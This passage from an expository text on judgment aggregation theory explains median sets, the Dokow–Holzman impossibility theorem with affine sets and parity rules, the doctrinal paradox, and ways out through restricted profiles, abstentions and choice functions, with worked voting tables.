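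Dropping anonymity helps little. Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, show that every monotone rule for the court that meets the usual conditions is an oligarchy. They also show that when logically independent premises determine a conclusion and every premise matters, a rule without a dictator exists only if the conclusion or its negation is equivalent to a conjunction of the premises or their negations. The conclusion "*p* or *q*" qualifies because its negation is "not *p* and not *q*". The conclusions "*p* if and only if *q*" and "*p*, and either *q* or *s*" do not, so they force a dictator.

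A small change in a hiring policy can make the same difference. Suppose an academic department grades candidates from 1 to 10 on research and on teaching. An oligarchy can make all the decisions consistently if the department hires those with at least 7 on both, but only a dictator can if it hires those whose grades add up to at least 10. Suppose some colleagues give a candidate 4 for research and 6 for teaching, and the rest give 6 and 4. Everyone wants to hire the candidate. But if the department awards a grade only when everyone thinks the candidate has earned it, the candidate gets 4 and 4, which add up to only 8.

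The unanimity rule can also favour yes on one proposition and no on another. Suppose a cabinet considers the claims *a*, "current emissions cause global warming", and *b*, "we should reduce emissions", along with "if *a*, then *b*". In standard logic, the negation of this conditional is the conjunction "*a* and not *b*". The only anonymous and monotone rule accepts *a* only if every minister does, but accepts *b* if at least one does.

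Dietrich argues that this reading of "if" is often unnatural. In ordinary speech, one can deny that emissions cause warming and also deny that, if they did, we should reduce them. On a reading that allows this, the only minimal infeasible combination is to accept *a* and "if *a*, then *b*" but reject *b*. The cabinet can then decide *b* by simple majority and require three quarters of the votes to accept each of the other two. If it accepted *a* and the conditional, at most a quarter of the ministers would have opposed each, and if a majority rejected *b*, less than half would have supported it. At least one minister would then hold all three views, which is infeasible, so the cabinet's judgements are always consistent.

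Quotas can also be low. Suppose a firm must hire at least three of five applicants and may hire all five. Each minimal infeasible combination is the rejection of three applicants. The firm can hire every applicant whom at least a third of its partners support. If this rule rejected three applicants, each would have the support of less than a third of the partners, so some partner would support none of the three and propose hiring at most two, which is below the minimum.

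### Median sets

Majority voting among an odd number of people is always consistent if no minimal infeasible combination has more than two positions. Such feasible sets are called median sets. Nehring and Puppe prove the converse, that majority voting sometimes gives an infeasible result on any other feasible set. If a minimal infeasible combination has three or more positions, any anonymous and monotone rule must require at least about two thirds of the votes for one of them, because winning coalitions for three of the positions must always have a voter in common.

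For example, let the issues be whether a candidate deserves at least 2 points, at least 3, and so on up to 10. A combination is infeasible only if it accepts a higher mark and rejects a lower one, so every minimal infeasible combination has two positions. If three examiners give 3, 5 and 9 points, majorities accept every statement up to "at least 5" and reject the rest, which gives the median grade, as in the vote on tax rates. In general, the majority's evaluation of any three feasible evaluations lies between each pair of them, so Nehring and Puppe call it their median.

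Constitutional choices can have the same structure. Suppose the member states of the European Union are deciding which policies to settle by majority vote in future. If settling defence policy that way requires doing the same for foreign policy, then a yes on defence and a no on foreign policy form a minimal infeasible combination. If every constraint has this form, with one policy requiring another, the states can safely vote on each policy separately.

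Whether a problem gives a median set depends on how one divides it into issues. Nehring and Puppe show this with rankings that allow ties. One can ask which sets of alternatives are bottom sets of the ranking instead of comparing pairs. A bottom set consists of some alternative and everything that ranks no higher. The ranking *a*, *b*, *c* has the bottom sets {*c*}, {*b*, *c*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*}, and the full set is a bottom set of every ranking. Two sets can both be bottom sets of the same ranking only if one contains the other. Every minimal infeasible combination is a pair that violates this condition, so majority voting on bottom sets always produces a ranking. In Condorcet's paradox, only the full set has a majority, so the result is a three-way tie.

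Nehring and Puppe leave it to the reader to judge whether this solves Arrow's problem. An example with four alternatives suggests that it does not:

| | Ranking, best first | Bottom sets |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | {*d*}, {*c*, *d*}, {*b*, *c*, *d*} |
| Voter 2 | *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* | {*d*}, {*b*, *d*}, {*a*, *b*, *d*} |
| Voter 3 | *c*, *d*, *a*, *b* | {*b*}, {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *b*, *d*} |
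| Majority | *c*, then *a* and *b* tied, then *d* | {*d*}, {*a*, *b*, *d*} |

All three voters prefer *a* to *b*, but the group ranks them equally. The rule respects unanimity about bottom sets, but not about pairs.

### Local dictators and anonymous rules

A rule without an overall dictator may still give one person control of some issues. Suppose a firm has four applicants, three of whom are siblings. It must hire at least one applicant and at most two of the siblings. Accepting the outsider belongs to no minimal infeasible combination, so the set is not totally blocked. However, the positions on the siblings all lead to one another, so one person must decide on all three. The others can influence only the decision about the outsider. For instance, the firm may hire the outsider if anyone is in favour.

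No such dictator is needed when two of the three applicants are siblings and the firm may hire at most one sibling. An odd number of partners can decide on each sibling by majority vote and hire the third applicant if at least one partner supports them. If no partner supports the third applicant, every partner supports exactly one sibling, so one sibling has a majority.

*Abstract Arrowian Aggregation* sorts feasible sets by how much they allow beyond the mere absence of a dictator. All the rules in the table are independent, unanimous and monotone:

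| Further demand on the rule | Feasible sets that allow it |
|---|---|
| Nobody dictates every issue | Those that are not totally blocked |
| Nobody dictates even one issue | Those in which no minimal infeasible combination contains three positions that all lead to one another and to their own opposites |
| Anonymity, for an odd number of people | The same as in the row above |
| Anonymity, for any number of people | Those in which no issue has a yes and a no that lead to each other |
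| Systematicity without a dictator, for three or more people | Median sets |

If the yes and the no on an issue lead to each other, the same coalitions win on both. An anonymous rule must then decide that issue by simple majority, which can tie when the number of people is even. Nehring and Puppe give an example with five issues where an anonymous rule exists only if the number of people is odd. Two of the issues cannot both receive a yes, and a yes on either restricts the answers to the other three. The only anonymous rule requires unanimity for a yes on either of those two and decides the other three by majority. Nehring and Puppe regard such cases as contrived.

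Where anonymity is possible for any number of people, some feasible evaluation always contains at most one position from each minimal infeasible combination. The group can use this evaluation as a default and keep each position in it unless everyone opposes that position. For the court, the default is to reject all three propositions. If a firm must hire at least as many women as men, one possible default is to hire all the women and none of the men. The firm then turns down a woman or hires a man only if everyone agrees to do so.

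Such unanimity rules can treat all issues alike, but they strongly favour one answer on each. Only median sets allow a rule that treats yes and no alike on every issue and lets no individual dictate the answer to any issue.

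## The Dokow–Holzman theorem for yes-or-no issues

Arrow did not assume monotonicity, so Nehring and Puppe's theorem yields his result only for monotone rules. The mathematicians Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman dropped the assumption and proved that a feasible set is an impossibility domain if and only if it is totally blocked and not affine. They presented the theorem at a congress in Marseille in July 2004 and published it in 2010.

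The condition about affine sets is necessary because affine sets allow parity rules, which are independent and unanimous but not monotone. If rules must be monotone, the conclusions "*p* if and only if *q*" and "*p*, and either *q* or *s*" both force a dictator. Without monotonicity, the first no longer does, because together with its premises it gives an affine set, so the group can use a parity rule. The second still allows only dictatorships, because its set is not affine.

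In a group of two, monotonicity need not be assumed, because unanimity makes a position win if both people hold it and lose if neither does, so added support can never turn a win into a loss. Total blockedness alone therefore guarantees a dictator. With three or more people, the only totally blocked sets that allow a non-dictatorial rule are the affine ones. Of the roughly 4.3 billion non-empty sets of evaluations on five issues, only 2,451 are affine.

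Mongin (2014), in *A Logical Tour of Judgment Aggregation Theory*, calls the result the canonical theorem of the field. Dietrich and List independently proved that its two conditions are sufficient for dictatorship. Mongin traces a weaker version of this sufficiency result to a 1952 paper by Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, published more than twenty years before Wilson's.

### Affine sets

The judges' earlier propositions *p*, *q* and "*p* if and only if *q*" are the standard example. Suppose each of three judges accepts a different one of them:

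| | *p* | *q* | *p* if and only if *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Judge 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The majority rejects *p*, *q* and their equivalence, which is inconsistent because two false propositions are equivalent. The parity rule accepts all three propositions, which is consistent, although only one judge in three accepts each.

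An affine set can impose several parity requirements at once. In one of Dokow and Holzman's examples, five issues must satisfy

*x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1 and *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ = 0,

where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The answers to the first two issues must therefore differ, the next requirement allows only an even number of yes answers among issues 2, 3 and 4, and issue 5 is free. Each requirement that does not follow from the others halves the number of feasible evaluations, here from 32 to 16 and then to 8. This is why the size of an affine set is always a power of two.

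A set is affine exactly when the column-by-column sum of any three of its evaluations is also feasible. It is therefore enough to check that the parity rule always gives a feasible result for three people. The test for median sets is the same, with majority voting in place of the parity rule.

In logical terms, affine sets arise exactly from propositions that one can express with only negation and equivalence. An equivalence is true when its two sides have the same truth value, so its truth depends only on whether the number of true sides is even or odd. The same holds for nested equivalences, where the parity is that of all the sides together. Conversely, one can write any parity requirement in this form. For instance, three issues that must receive an even number of yes answers can be *p*, *q* and "it is not the case that *p* if and only if *q*". The truth of "*p* and *q*" or of "*p* or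 *q*" depends on more than parity.

### Why the two conditions force a dictator

Each step of the proof starts from a minimal infeasible combination. The aim is to find a profile in which every individual's evaluation is feasible but the group adopts the whole combination. Rejecting any one position in the combination is enough to make an individual's evaluation feasible.

The first step is the same as in Dietrich and List's proof. A coalition that wins at the start of an arrow in the entailment graph also wins at its end, so on a totally blocked set the same coalitions win for every position. Because they win for both yes and no on each issue, exactly one of any coalition and its complement wins.

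Nehring and Puppe could use their intersection property at this point, but Dokow and Holzman need a different argument because that property depends on monotonicity. For example, under the parity rule in the table of judges, each judge alone is a winning coalition. These three coalitions have no member in common, yet the court's judgements are always consistent.

As Nehring and Puppe had shown, a totally blocked set has a minimal infeasible combination of at least three positions. Suppose that a winning coalition consists of two separate parts, *T* and *U*, and that neither part wins by itself:

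| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Other positions in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of *T* | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| Members of *U* | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| Everyone else | accept | accept | reject | accept |

Since *T* loses, the people outside *T* win, so the group adopts position 1. It adopts position 2 because *U* loses, and position 3 because the original winning coalition supports it. The group has again adopted the whole combination. So if a winning coalition splits into two parts, one of them must win. If we start with the whole society and keep dividing the winning part, we reach a single person, *d*, who wins alone.

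This much also holds for affine sets, where it does not make *d* a dictator. Under the parity rule, the group accepts *p* when only one judge accepts it, but rejects *p* when exactly one other judge agrees. To complete the proof, one must show that a winning coalition still wins when it gains members.

Dietrich and List derived this from the requirement that some minimal infeasible combination become feasible if one reverses an even number of its positions. Dokow and Holzman prove that every non-affine set has a minimal infeasible combination for which reversing two positions is enough.

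Suppose, to the contrary, that reversing two positions never makes a minimal infeasible combination feasible. Then reversing two positions in such a combination gives another minimal infeasible combination. If the result were not minimal, it would contain a smaller minimal infeasible combination. The smaller one would have to include both reversed positions, because reversing only one of them makes the original feasible. But reversing both back would turn the smaller combination into a proper part of the original, which is feasible because the original is minimal, and this contradicts the supposition.

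Repeatedly reversing positions two at a time therefore produces only infeasible combinations, and it reaches every pattern of answers to the same issues whose number of yes answers has the same parity as the original's. If the original has an even number of yes answers, for example, every pattern with an even number is infeasible, so the number of yes answers on these issues must be odd. Each minimal infeasible combination gives one such parity requirement, and together the requirements define the feasible set, which is therefore affine.

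On a set that is not affine, then, a winning coalition still wins when members are added to it. Every coalition that contains *d* wins, and every other coalition loses because its complement contains *d*. So *d* is a dictator.

For systematic rules, the proof does not require total blockedness and works on every set that is not a median set. A unanimous and systematic rule without a dictator is therefore possible only on median sets and affine sets.

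### Rules for all other feasible sets

Both conditions are also necessary. If a set is not totally blocked, some position has no path to some other position. Let *A* contain the position with no such path and every position that one can reach from it, and let *B* contain the rest. No arrow leads from *A* to *B*. Dokow and Holzman then define a rule for any society of two or more people:

| Where the two positions on an issue belong | How the group decides the issue |
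|---|---|
| Both in *A* | Person 1 decides. |
| Both in *B* | Person 2 decides. |
| One in each | The group adopts the position in *A* if anyone holds it, and the position in *B* only if everyone does. |

For the court's propositions *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*", *A* can consist of the three rejections and *B* of the three acceptances. The rule then accepts a proposition only if all judges do. If a firm fills two unrelated posts, each from three candidates, *A* can contain the positions on one post and *B* those on the other. Person 1 then decides who fills one post, and person 2 decides the other. No rule for this firm can give a third person any influence, because each post must have a single dictator.

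To see that the result is always feasible, suppose that the group adopts a minimal infeasible combination. Nobody holds all of it. If every position in it that person 1 did not decide had unanimous support, person 1 would hold the whole combination, and the same is true of person 2. At least two of its positions must lack unanimous support, because if only one did, anyone who held that position would hold the whole combination. The combination must therefore contain two different positions, *u* and *v*, such that *u* is in *A* and the opposite of *v* is in *B*. But *u* conditionally entails the opposite of *v*, so there would be an arrow from *A* to *B*, which is a contradiction.

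If a set is affine, the group can use a parity rule based on any three of its members. When the set is also totally blocked, there are no other ways to avoid a dictator. The proof rests on the fact that if coalitions *S* and *T* both lose, so does the coalition of people who belong to exactly one of them. Suppose that it won, and take a minimal infeasible combination of at least three positions:

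| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Other positions in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In *S* only | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| In *T* only | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| In neither | accept | accept | reject | accept |
| In both | reject | reject | reject | accept |

People in both coalitions reject three positions of the combination. Their row need not be feasible in general, but on an affine set it is, because it is the sum of the other three rows. The group would then adopt the whole combination, which is impossible.

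It follows that adding one person to a coalition changes whether it wins if that person wins alone, and otherwise makes no difference. One can build any coalition by adding people one at a time to the empty coalition, which loses. A coalition therefore wins exactly when it contains an odd number of the people who win alone, which is a parity rule.

### Courts that vote on more than three propositions

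The usual versions of the doctrinal paradox have two premises and a conclusion that depends on them. Dokow and Holzman point out that none of these is an impossibility domain. If the conclusion is a conjunction or a disjunction of the premises or their negations, an oligarchy works. If it is an equivalence or the negation of one, a parity rule works. If it depends on only one premise, majority voting works. Dokow and Holzman suggest this may be why List and Pettit assumed more about the rule than Arrow had.

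A fourth proposition can change the result. Suppose that the court must judge *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and "*p* or *q*". The feasible evaluations are (0,0,0,0), (0,1,0,1), (1,0,0,1) and (1,1,1,1). A single circuit of entailments passes through all eight positions:

| From | Given | To |
|---|---|---|
| yes to *p* | yes to *q* | yes to "*p* and *q*" |
| yes to "*p* and *q*" | nothing further | yes to "*p* or *q*" |
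| yes to "*p* or *q*" | no to *p* | yes to *q* |
| yes to *q* | no to "*p* and *q*" | no to *p* |
| no to *p* | no to *q* | no to "*p* or *q*" |
| no to "*p* or *q*" | nothing further | no to "*p* and *q*" |
| no to "*p* and *q*" | yes to *p* | no to *q* |
| no to *q* | yes to "*p* or *q*" | yes to *p* |

The set is therefore totally blocked. It is also not affine, because the first three evaluations add up to (1,1,0,0), which accepts *p* and *q* but rejects "*p* and *q*". Counting its members would not have shown this, since four is a power of two. Because the set is totally blocked and not affine, only a dictatorship is independent and unanimous.

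The oligarchy that worked for three propositions fails here, just as it did when the agenda included "neither", the negation of "*p* or *q*".

The same thing happens if the judges vote on the law itself. Mongin's version of the paradox has four propositions: the contract was valid, the defendant broke it, the defendant is liable, and the defendant is liable if and only if the first two propositions are true. The fourth is the legal doctrine. A judge who rejects both the doctrine and the validity of the contract must hold that the defendant is liable, since otherwise the doctrine would be correct in this case. So rejecting one proposition can lead to accepting another, which never happens when the law is fixed. Mongin shows that the enlarged set is totally blocked and not affine.

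Mongin (2018) notes in *Judgment Aggregation* that judges usually apply the law instead of voting on it. The court then decides only the original three propositions and can use an oligarchy.

Mongin also points out that one cannot infer from the theorem exactly which rules a set allows when it does not force a dictator. Dokow and Holzman supply this information in a companion paper for agendas in propositional logic that include every simple claim occurring in a compound one. They show how to tell from the propositions whether dictatorship is unavoidable, and they determine all the independent and unanimous rules. For *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*", these are exactly the oligarchies that accept a proposition only when all their members do. Nehring and Puppe's earlier proof of this assumed monotonicity. The companion paper also examines the effect of replacing unanimity with the weaker demand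 that every feasible evaluation be the group's result on some profile.

### Arrow's theorem and the theorem on group membership

The set of strict rankings of three or more alternatives is totally blocked, because chains of entailments link all comparisons. It is also not affine, because the size of an affine set is a power of two, while the number of strict rankings of *k* alternatives is *k*!, which is divisible by 3 when *k* is at least 3. Arrow's theorem for strict rankings follows. Nehring used the same entailments in 2003, but without the condition on affine sets he could obtain only the version for monotone rules.

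Arrow's original theorem, which allows ties, does not follow so directly. Dokow and Holzman derive it from a separate theory in which people can abstain on some issues. Mongin considers this route subtle but thinks social choice theorists may find it disappointingly roundabout.

The dictatorship theorem of Kasher and Rubinstein follows in the same way. Suppose there are *m* candidates for membership, with *m* at least 3, and every list must include somebody and leave somebody out. This set is totally blocked, like the other committee problems that Nehring and Puppe's theorem covers. The number of feasible lists is

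2ᵐ − 2 = 2(2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1).

The number in brackets is odd and greater than 1, so the total is not a power of two. The set is therefore not affine, which makes it an impossibility domain.

This argument does not require the candidates to be the voters. List (2006), in *Which worlds are possible?*, applies it to a panel of experts who judge which of several possible worlds (complete descriptions of how things might be) the evidence leaves open. Each expert, and the panel as a whole, must leave at least one world open and rule out at least one.

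Suppose nine experts consider three possible worlds, and the panel leaves a world open if the number of experts who do so reaches some threshold. If each expert leaves open only one world, with three experts for each world, a threshold above three rules out every world. If each expert instead rules out only one world, again with three experts for each, then six experts leave each world open, and a threshold of six or less leaves them all open. No threshold avoids both outcomes. List finds this surprising because each expert accepts only one proposition, that the actual world is among those the expert leaves open, whereas the usual paradoxes involve several connected propositions.

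### Small changes in what is feasible

Suppose botanists sort plants into at most two unnamed classes, and the issues are whether each pair of plants belongs together. Three plants cannot all be in different classes, so either all three pairs belong together or exactly one does, and the number of yes answers is odd. Conversely, if the number of yes answers is odd for every three plants, the answers sort the plants into at most two classes. The feasible set is therefore affine, and three botanists can use the parity rule.

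Requiring exactly two classes removes only the partition that puts all the plants together. This leaves 2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1 partitions of *m* plants, which is an odd number greater than 1 when *m* is at least 3, so the set is no longer affine. It is still totally blocked, and Mongin uses the theorem to show that one botanist must be a dictator. With no limit on the number of classes, the set is not totally blocked and the rules are oligarchies.

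For sets in which feasibility depends only on the number of yes answers, a classification in *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* by Filmus settles every case. Apart from the trivial case in which everything is feasible, a group can avoid a dictator only if the requirement has one of these forms:

| Permitted number of yes answers | A rule without a dictator |
|---|---|
| Any even number, or any odd number | A parity rule with three members |
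| At least *w*, with or without the option of none | Yes if anyone says yes |
| At most *w*, with or without the option of all | Yes only if everyone says yes |

A club that must admit either nobody or at least three of its five applicants can admit everyone who has at least one supporter. If it must instead admit exactly one or four of six applicants, one member has to make all the decisions.

### Preferences that may contain cycles

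Arrow's theorem assumes that everyone's preferences form a ranking. The mathematician Gil Kalai asked whether it still holds if people may choose less rationally. *On the Arrow property* (2001) addresses his question for choice functions, which pick one alternative from each set on offer. If the sets are pairs, a person's choices form a tournament, which records a winner for each pair and may contain cycles.

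Kalai considered classes of tournaments that stay the same when the alternatives are renamed. Rankings form such a class. He expected that, for four or more alternatives, Arrow's theorem would hold for every such class that does not contain all tournaments. Eyal Beigman showed that this is false in general, but true for monotone rules and for rules that are not systematic.

Dokow and Holzman's theorem explains why. All of Kalai's classes are totally blocked, so the only exceptions are affine ones, where parity rules are available. With four alternatives, one exception consists of the eight tournaments in which one alternative beats the other three and those three form a cycle. They are exactly the tournaments in which each alternative wins an odd number of its comparisons. Here is an example with three voters, where 1 means that the alternative named first wins:

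| | *a* over *b* | *a* over *c* | *a* over *d* | *b* over *c* | *b* over *d* | *c* over *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first voter puts *a* above everything else, the second *b* and the third *c*. No alternative beats all the others in the majority's tournament, so that tournament does not belong to the class. Under the parity rule, *c* beats the other three, and among those three *b* beats *a*, *a* beats *d* and *d* beats *b*.

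This construction fails for six alternatives. They give 15 comparisons and hence 15 wins, but six odd numbers always add up to an even number. Requiring each alternative to win an even number of times also fails, because the total would again be even. Dokow and Holzman find that no other affine class works either, and that the same is true whenever the number of alternatives leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 (6, 10, 14 and so on), so Kalai's expectation was correct for these numbers.

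## Ways out for yes-or-no issues

To avoid a dictator on an impossibility domain, a group must relax one of the theorem's other requirements. It can rely on members' views fitting together well enough for majority voting to work, leave some questions open, or stop deciding each question separately.

### Profiles on which majority voting works

Majority voting gives infeasible results only on some profiles. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) describes a condition that prevents such results, called unidimensional alignment. A profile satisfies it if one can line people up from left to right so that, on every issue, everyone who says yes stands on one side of everyone who says no. The order of people must be the same for every issue, but the dividing point and the side that says yes may change.

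In List's example, five people judge the two premises, liability and the legal doctrine itself, the agenda that Mongin showed to be an impossibility domain:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *q* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Liable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctrine | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The majority's column is the same as that of person 3, who stands in the middle. This always happens when the number of people is odd, because if the middle person says yes on an issue, everyone on at least one side of them says yes too, which makes a majority. The same holds for no. The group therefore adopts the evaluation of one of its members, which is feasible. If the number of people is even, the group accepts what both middle people accept and has a tie wherever they differ.

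The middle person is not a dictator, because somebody else may stand in the middle in another profile.

List suggests that alignment can arise when people agree on what their disagreement is about. For instance, they may all see a set of political questions as running along a line from liberal to conservative, with a threshold for each proposition beyond which people accept it. They can then disagree on every proposition and still be aligned. The judges in the doctrinal paradox are not aligned, because each is alone on one issue. Judge 1 is alone in accepting liability, Judge 2 in denying the breach and Judge 3 in denying the contract. Anyone who is alone on an issue must be at one of the two ends of the line, and three judges cannot all be at an end.

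List points out that alignment is sufficient but not necessary for a consistent majority. *Majority voting on restricted domains* (Dietrich and List 2010) gives a weaker sufficient condition, value restriction, which requires every minimal infeasible combination to contain two positions that no individual holds together. If each of those positions had a majority, the two majorities would share at least one member, who would hold both, so a majority can't accept every position in the combination. Majority voting works on median sets for the same reason.

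For the court's three propositions, the two conditions come to the same thing. Both require that at least one of the evaluations (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) not occur. With rankings they come apart:

| | Ranking | *a* over *b* | *b* over *c* | *c* over *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2 | *a*, *b*, *c* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | *a*, *c*, *b* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 4 | *b*, *c*, *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
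| Voter 5 | *c*, *b*, *a* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | *a*, *b*, *c* | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Nobody ranks *a* in the middle, so nobody says yes to both the first and the third question, and nobody says no to both. Each of the two cycles needs one of these pairs of answers, so the profile is value-restricted, but it is not aligned. The first question requires voters 4 and 5 to occupy one end of the line and the other three the rest. Voters 3 and 5 then cannot occupy an end by themselves, as the second question requires.

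For complete rankings, value restriction is equivalent to the economist Amartya Sen's 1966 condition that among any three alternatives, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked preferences over tax rates meet this condition because nobody ranks the middle of any three rates last. Dietrich and List also describe conditions between alignment and value restriction, under which the line may differ from topic to topic, so a person can be on the left on social questions and on the right on economic ones.

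All these conditions depend only on which views occur, regardless of how many people hold them. If three of five judges hold (1,1,1), one holds (1,0,0) and one holds (0,1,0), value restriction fails, but the majority result is still (1,1,1).

Dietrich and List give a reason to prefer majority voting where it works. They consider anonymous rules that treat acceptance and rejection alike, in settings where people may leave issues open, and prove that any such rule that is always consistent must be majority voting. Suppose a claim could pass with *k* supporters out of *n*, where *k* is at most half of *n*. Equal treatment implies that its negation passes with either *k* or *n* − *k* supporters. There are then enough people to support both sides at once, so if the rest stay silent, the group accepts both the claim and its negation. The proof does not assume independence, which follows from the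 other conditions.

### Limiting profiles and limiting the feasible set

Restricting the profiles is different from making *X* smaller, because a smaller *X* also limits which evaluations the group can reach. This can create a dictator where there was none. For example, the botanists could use a parity rule when they sorted plants into at most two classes, but not when they had to use exactly two, although that requirement removed only one partition.

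Alignment, by contrast, allows a person to hold any evaluation in *X*, provided that the others' evaluations fit with it. No voting procedure can enforce this condition, because a ballot paper has to list the permitted answers before anyone knows how the other voters will answer.

One can enforce value restriction by choosing in advance which two positions nobody may combine. A court could forbid its judges to find that there was a valid contract without also finding the defendant liable. This leaves (0,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,1). The majority then never combines the two positions either, so the court has in effect replaced *X* with a median set. According to Dietrich and List, any common list of permitted ballots must have this form if majority voting on it always gives a consistent result and adding any ballot would end that guarantee.

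The drawback in the example is that a judge who thinks the contract was valid and that nobody broke it may not say so. Without such a ban, the court has no guarantee that its judges' views will fit together, so it still needs a procedure for when they don't.

### Leaving questions open

Another way out is to let the group leave some questions unanswered, as the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors argued in 2006. He called completeness, the requirement to take a position on every issue, a "strong and unnatural assumption" and held that the existing impossibility theorems depended on it.

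Dropping completeness offers only a limited way out. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions*, extended their theorem to evaluations that may leave some issues open. When abstentions are allowed, the conditions on the feasible set that would otherwise force a dictatorship force an oligarchy instead. Society then adopts any position that all members of a fixed group hold, and abstains if they contradict one another.

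Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, independently obtained closely related results. They let the group leave issues open and do not require consistency, but they do require deductive closure, meaning the group must accept any proposition on the agenda that follows from the ones it has accepted. On a totally blocked and non-affine set, the only independent rules that respect unanimity are still the oligarchies. If the rule must also be monotone, the same holds for any totally blocked set.

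The tables from their earlier proof show why. In each, the group adopts all but one of the positions in a minimal infeasible combination, and deductive closure makes it reject the last one. So the same coalitions still win for every position, a winning coalition still wins when it gains members, and the overlap of two winning coalitions still wins. But one step of the dictatorship proof fails, because the complement of a losing coalition need not win when the group may stay silent. The argument therefore stops where it did for partitions, with a set *M* of people that every winning coalition contains.

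Gärdenfors had already proved a weaker result of this kind, in which the oligarchs' agreement is enough for a group position but may not be necessary. His theorem requires an infinite agenda with many logical connections. Dietrich and List's theorem also applies to small agendas, so it strengthens the case against his proposed way out, although they share his doubts about completeness.

The only anonymous oligarchy is the one that includes everybody. In the doctrinal paradox, it reaches no judgement on the contract, the breach or liability, because the three judges disagree on each. A scientific panel can leave questions open in its report, but a court has to decide the case. Each additional oligarch also makes it more likely that the group will reach no judgement on a question.

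Giving up deductive closure as well would allow lower thresholds. Suppose that nine judges adopt a position only if at least seven of them hold it. If five hold (1,1,1), two hold (1,0,0) and two hold (0,1,0), the court finds that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, but takes no position on liability, which five judges support and four oppose. The court never contradicts itself under this rule, because at most two judges reject any position it adopts, so at least three judges hold all of any three such positions. However, the parties would find it hard to understand why the court accepts both premises but doesn't draw the conclusion.

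### Ties and incomplete rankings

Abstentions also let Dokow and Holzman recover Arrow's theorem in its original form, with ties. A tie between two alternatives counts as an abstention on the question which of them is better. Suppose Ann and Bob are the oligarchs:

| | *a* or *b*? | *b* or *c*? | *a* or *c*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: *a*, *c*, *b* | *a* | *c* | *a* |
| Bob: *b*, *a*, *c* | *b* | *b* | *a* |
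| Group | open | open | *a* |

If an open question counts as a tie, the group ranks *a* as tied with *b* and *b* as tied with *c*, but puts *a* above *c*. A ranking with ties does not allow this, because two alternatives tied with the same third must be tied with each other. Any two oligarchs could produce this profile, so there can be only one oligarch, who is Arrow's dictator. In this version of the theorem, the dictator imposes every strict preference, but somebody else may break the dictator's ties.

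In 1969 the philosopher Allan Gibbard examined a weaker requirement, under which the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be. The last row of the table is then an acceptable result, and Gibbard proved that the group has an oligarchy. Dokow and Holzman also derive this theorem, along with some results on preferences that appear to be new.

Weymark reaches a similar conclusion in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* by relaxing a different condition. The group's ranking must be fully transitive but may leave pairs unranked. When two oligarchs have opposite strict preferences, Weymark's group leaves the two alternatives unranked, while Gibbard's declares them equally good.

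### Choosing instead of ranking

A group that can choose may not need a ranking. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, start from choices. A menu is a set of alternatives on offer, and a choice function states which of them are acceptable, with at least one acceptable alternative on every finite menu. Each issue is whether a given alternative is acceptable from a given menu that contains it. Individuals and the group must meet the same standards of consistency, and the aggregation rules are unanimous, independent and monotone.

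Two standards relate choices from different menus. Contraction requires that an alternative acceptable from a menu remain acceptable from any smaller menu that contains it. Expansion requires that an alternative acceptable from each of two menus also be acceptable from the two combined. Choices that meet both are called binary because they pick the best alternatives according to some pairwise comparison. Kretz and Puppe prove that every rule of this kind on binary choice functions is a dictatorship.

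An oligarchy fails there. Let the group accept whatever Ann or Bob would choose:

| Menu | Ann: *a*, *b*, *c* | Bob: *c*, *b*, *a* | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* and *b* |
| *b*, *c* | *b* | *c* | *b* and *c* |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* | *c* | *a* and *c* |

The group accepts *b* from both pairs but not from the full menu, which violates expansion.

Path independence allows such a result. It requires that choosing in stages not change the outcome. An employer who shortlists some of one half of the applicants and then compares the shortlist with the other half must end up with the same people as one who considers everybody at once. Path-independent choosers behave as if they had several rankings in mind and accepted whatever comes first in any of them. If Ann has one set of rankings and Bob has another, the group can use both sets, and its choices will also be path-independent.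 Kretz and Puppe show that the only possible rules are these oligarchies, in which the group accepts an alternative exactly when at least one person in a fixed set does.

The impossibility comes mostly from expansion. With at least four alternatives, expansion leads almost to a dictatorship even without contraction. One person determines the choice from every menu except the full one. From the full menu, the group must accept whatever that person chooses but may also accept other alternatives. If no consistency between menus is required, low quotas become possible, such as a third of the votes when there are three alternatives.

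These oligarchies answer every question, so they do not literally abstain. But if Ann and Bob disagree, the group has two acceptable alternatives and no way of choosing between them. With many oligarchs, it may accept every available alternative.

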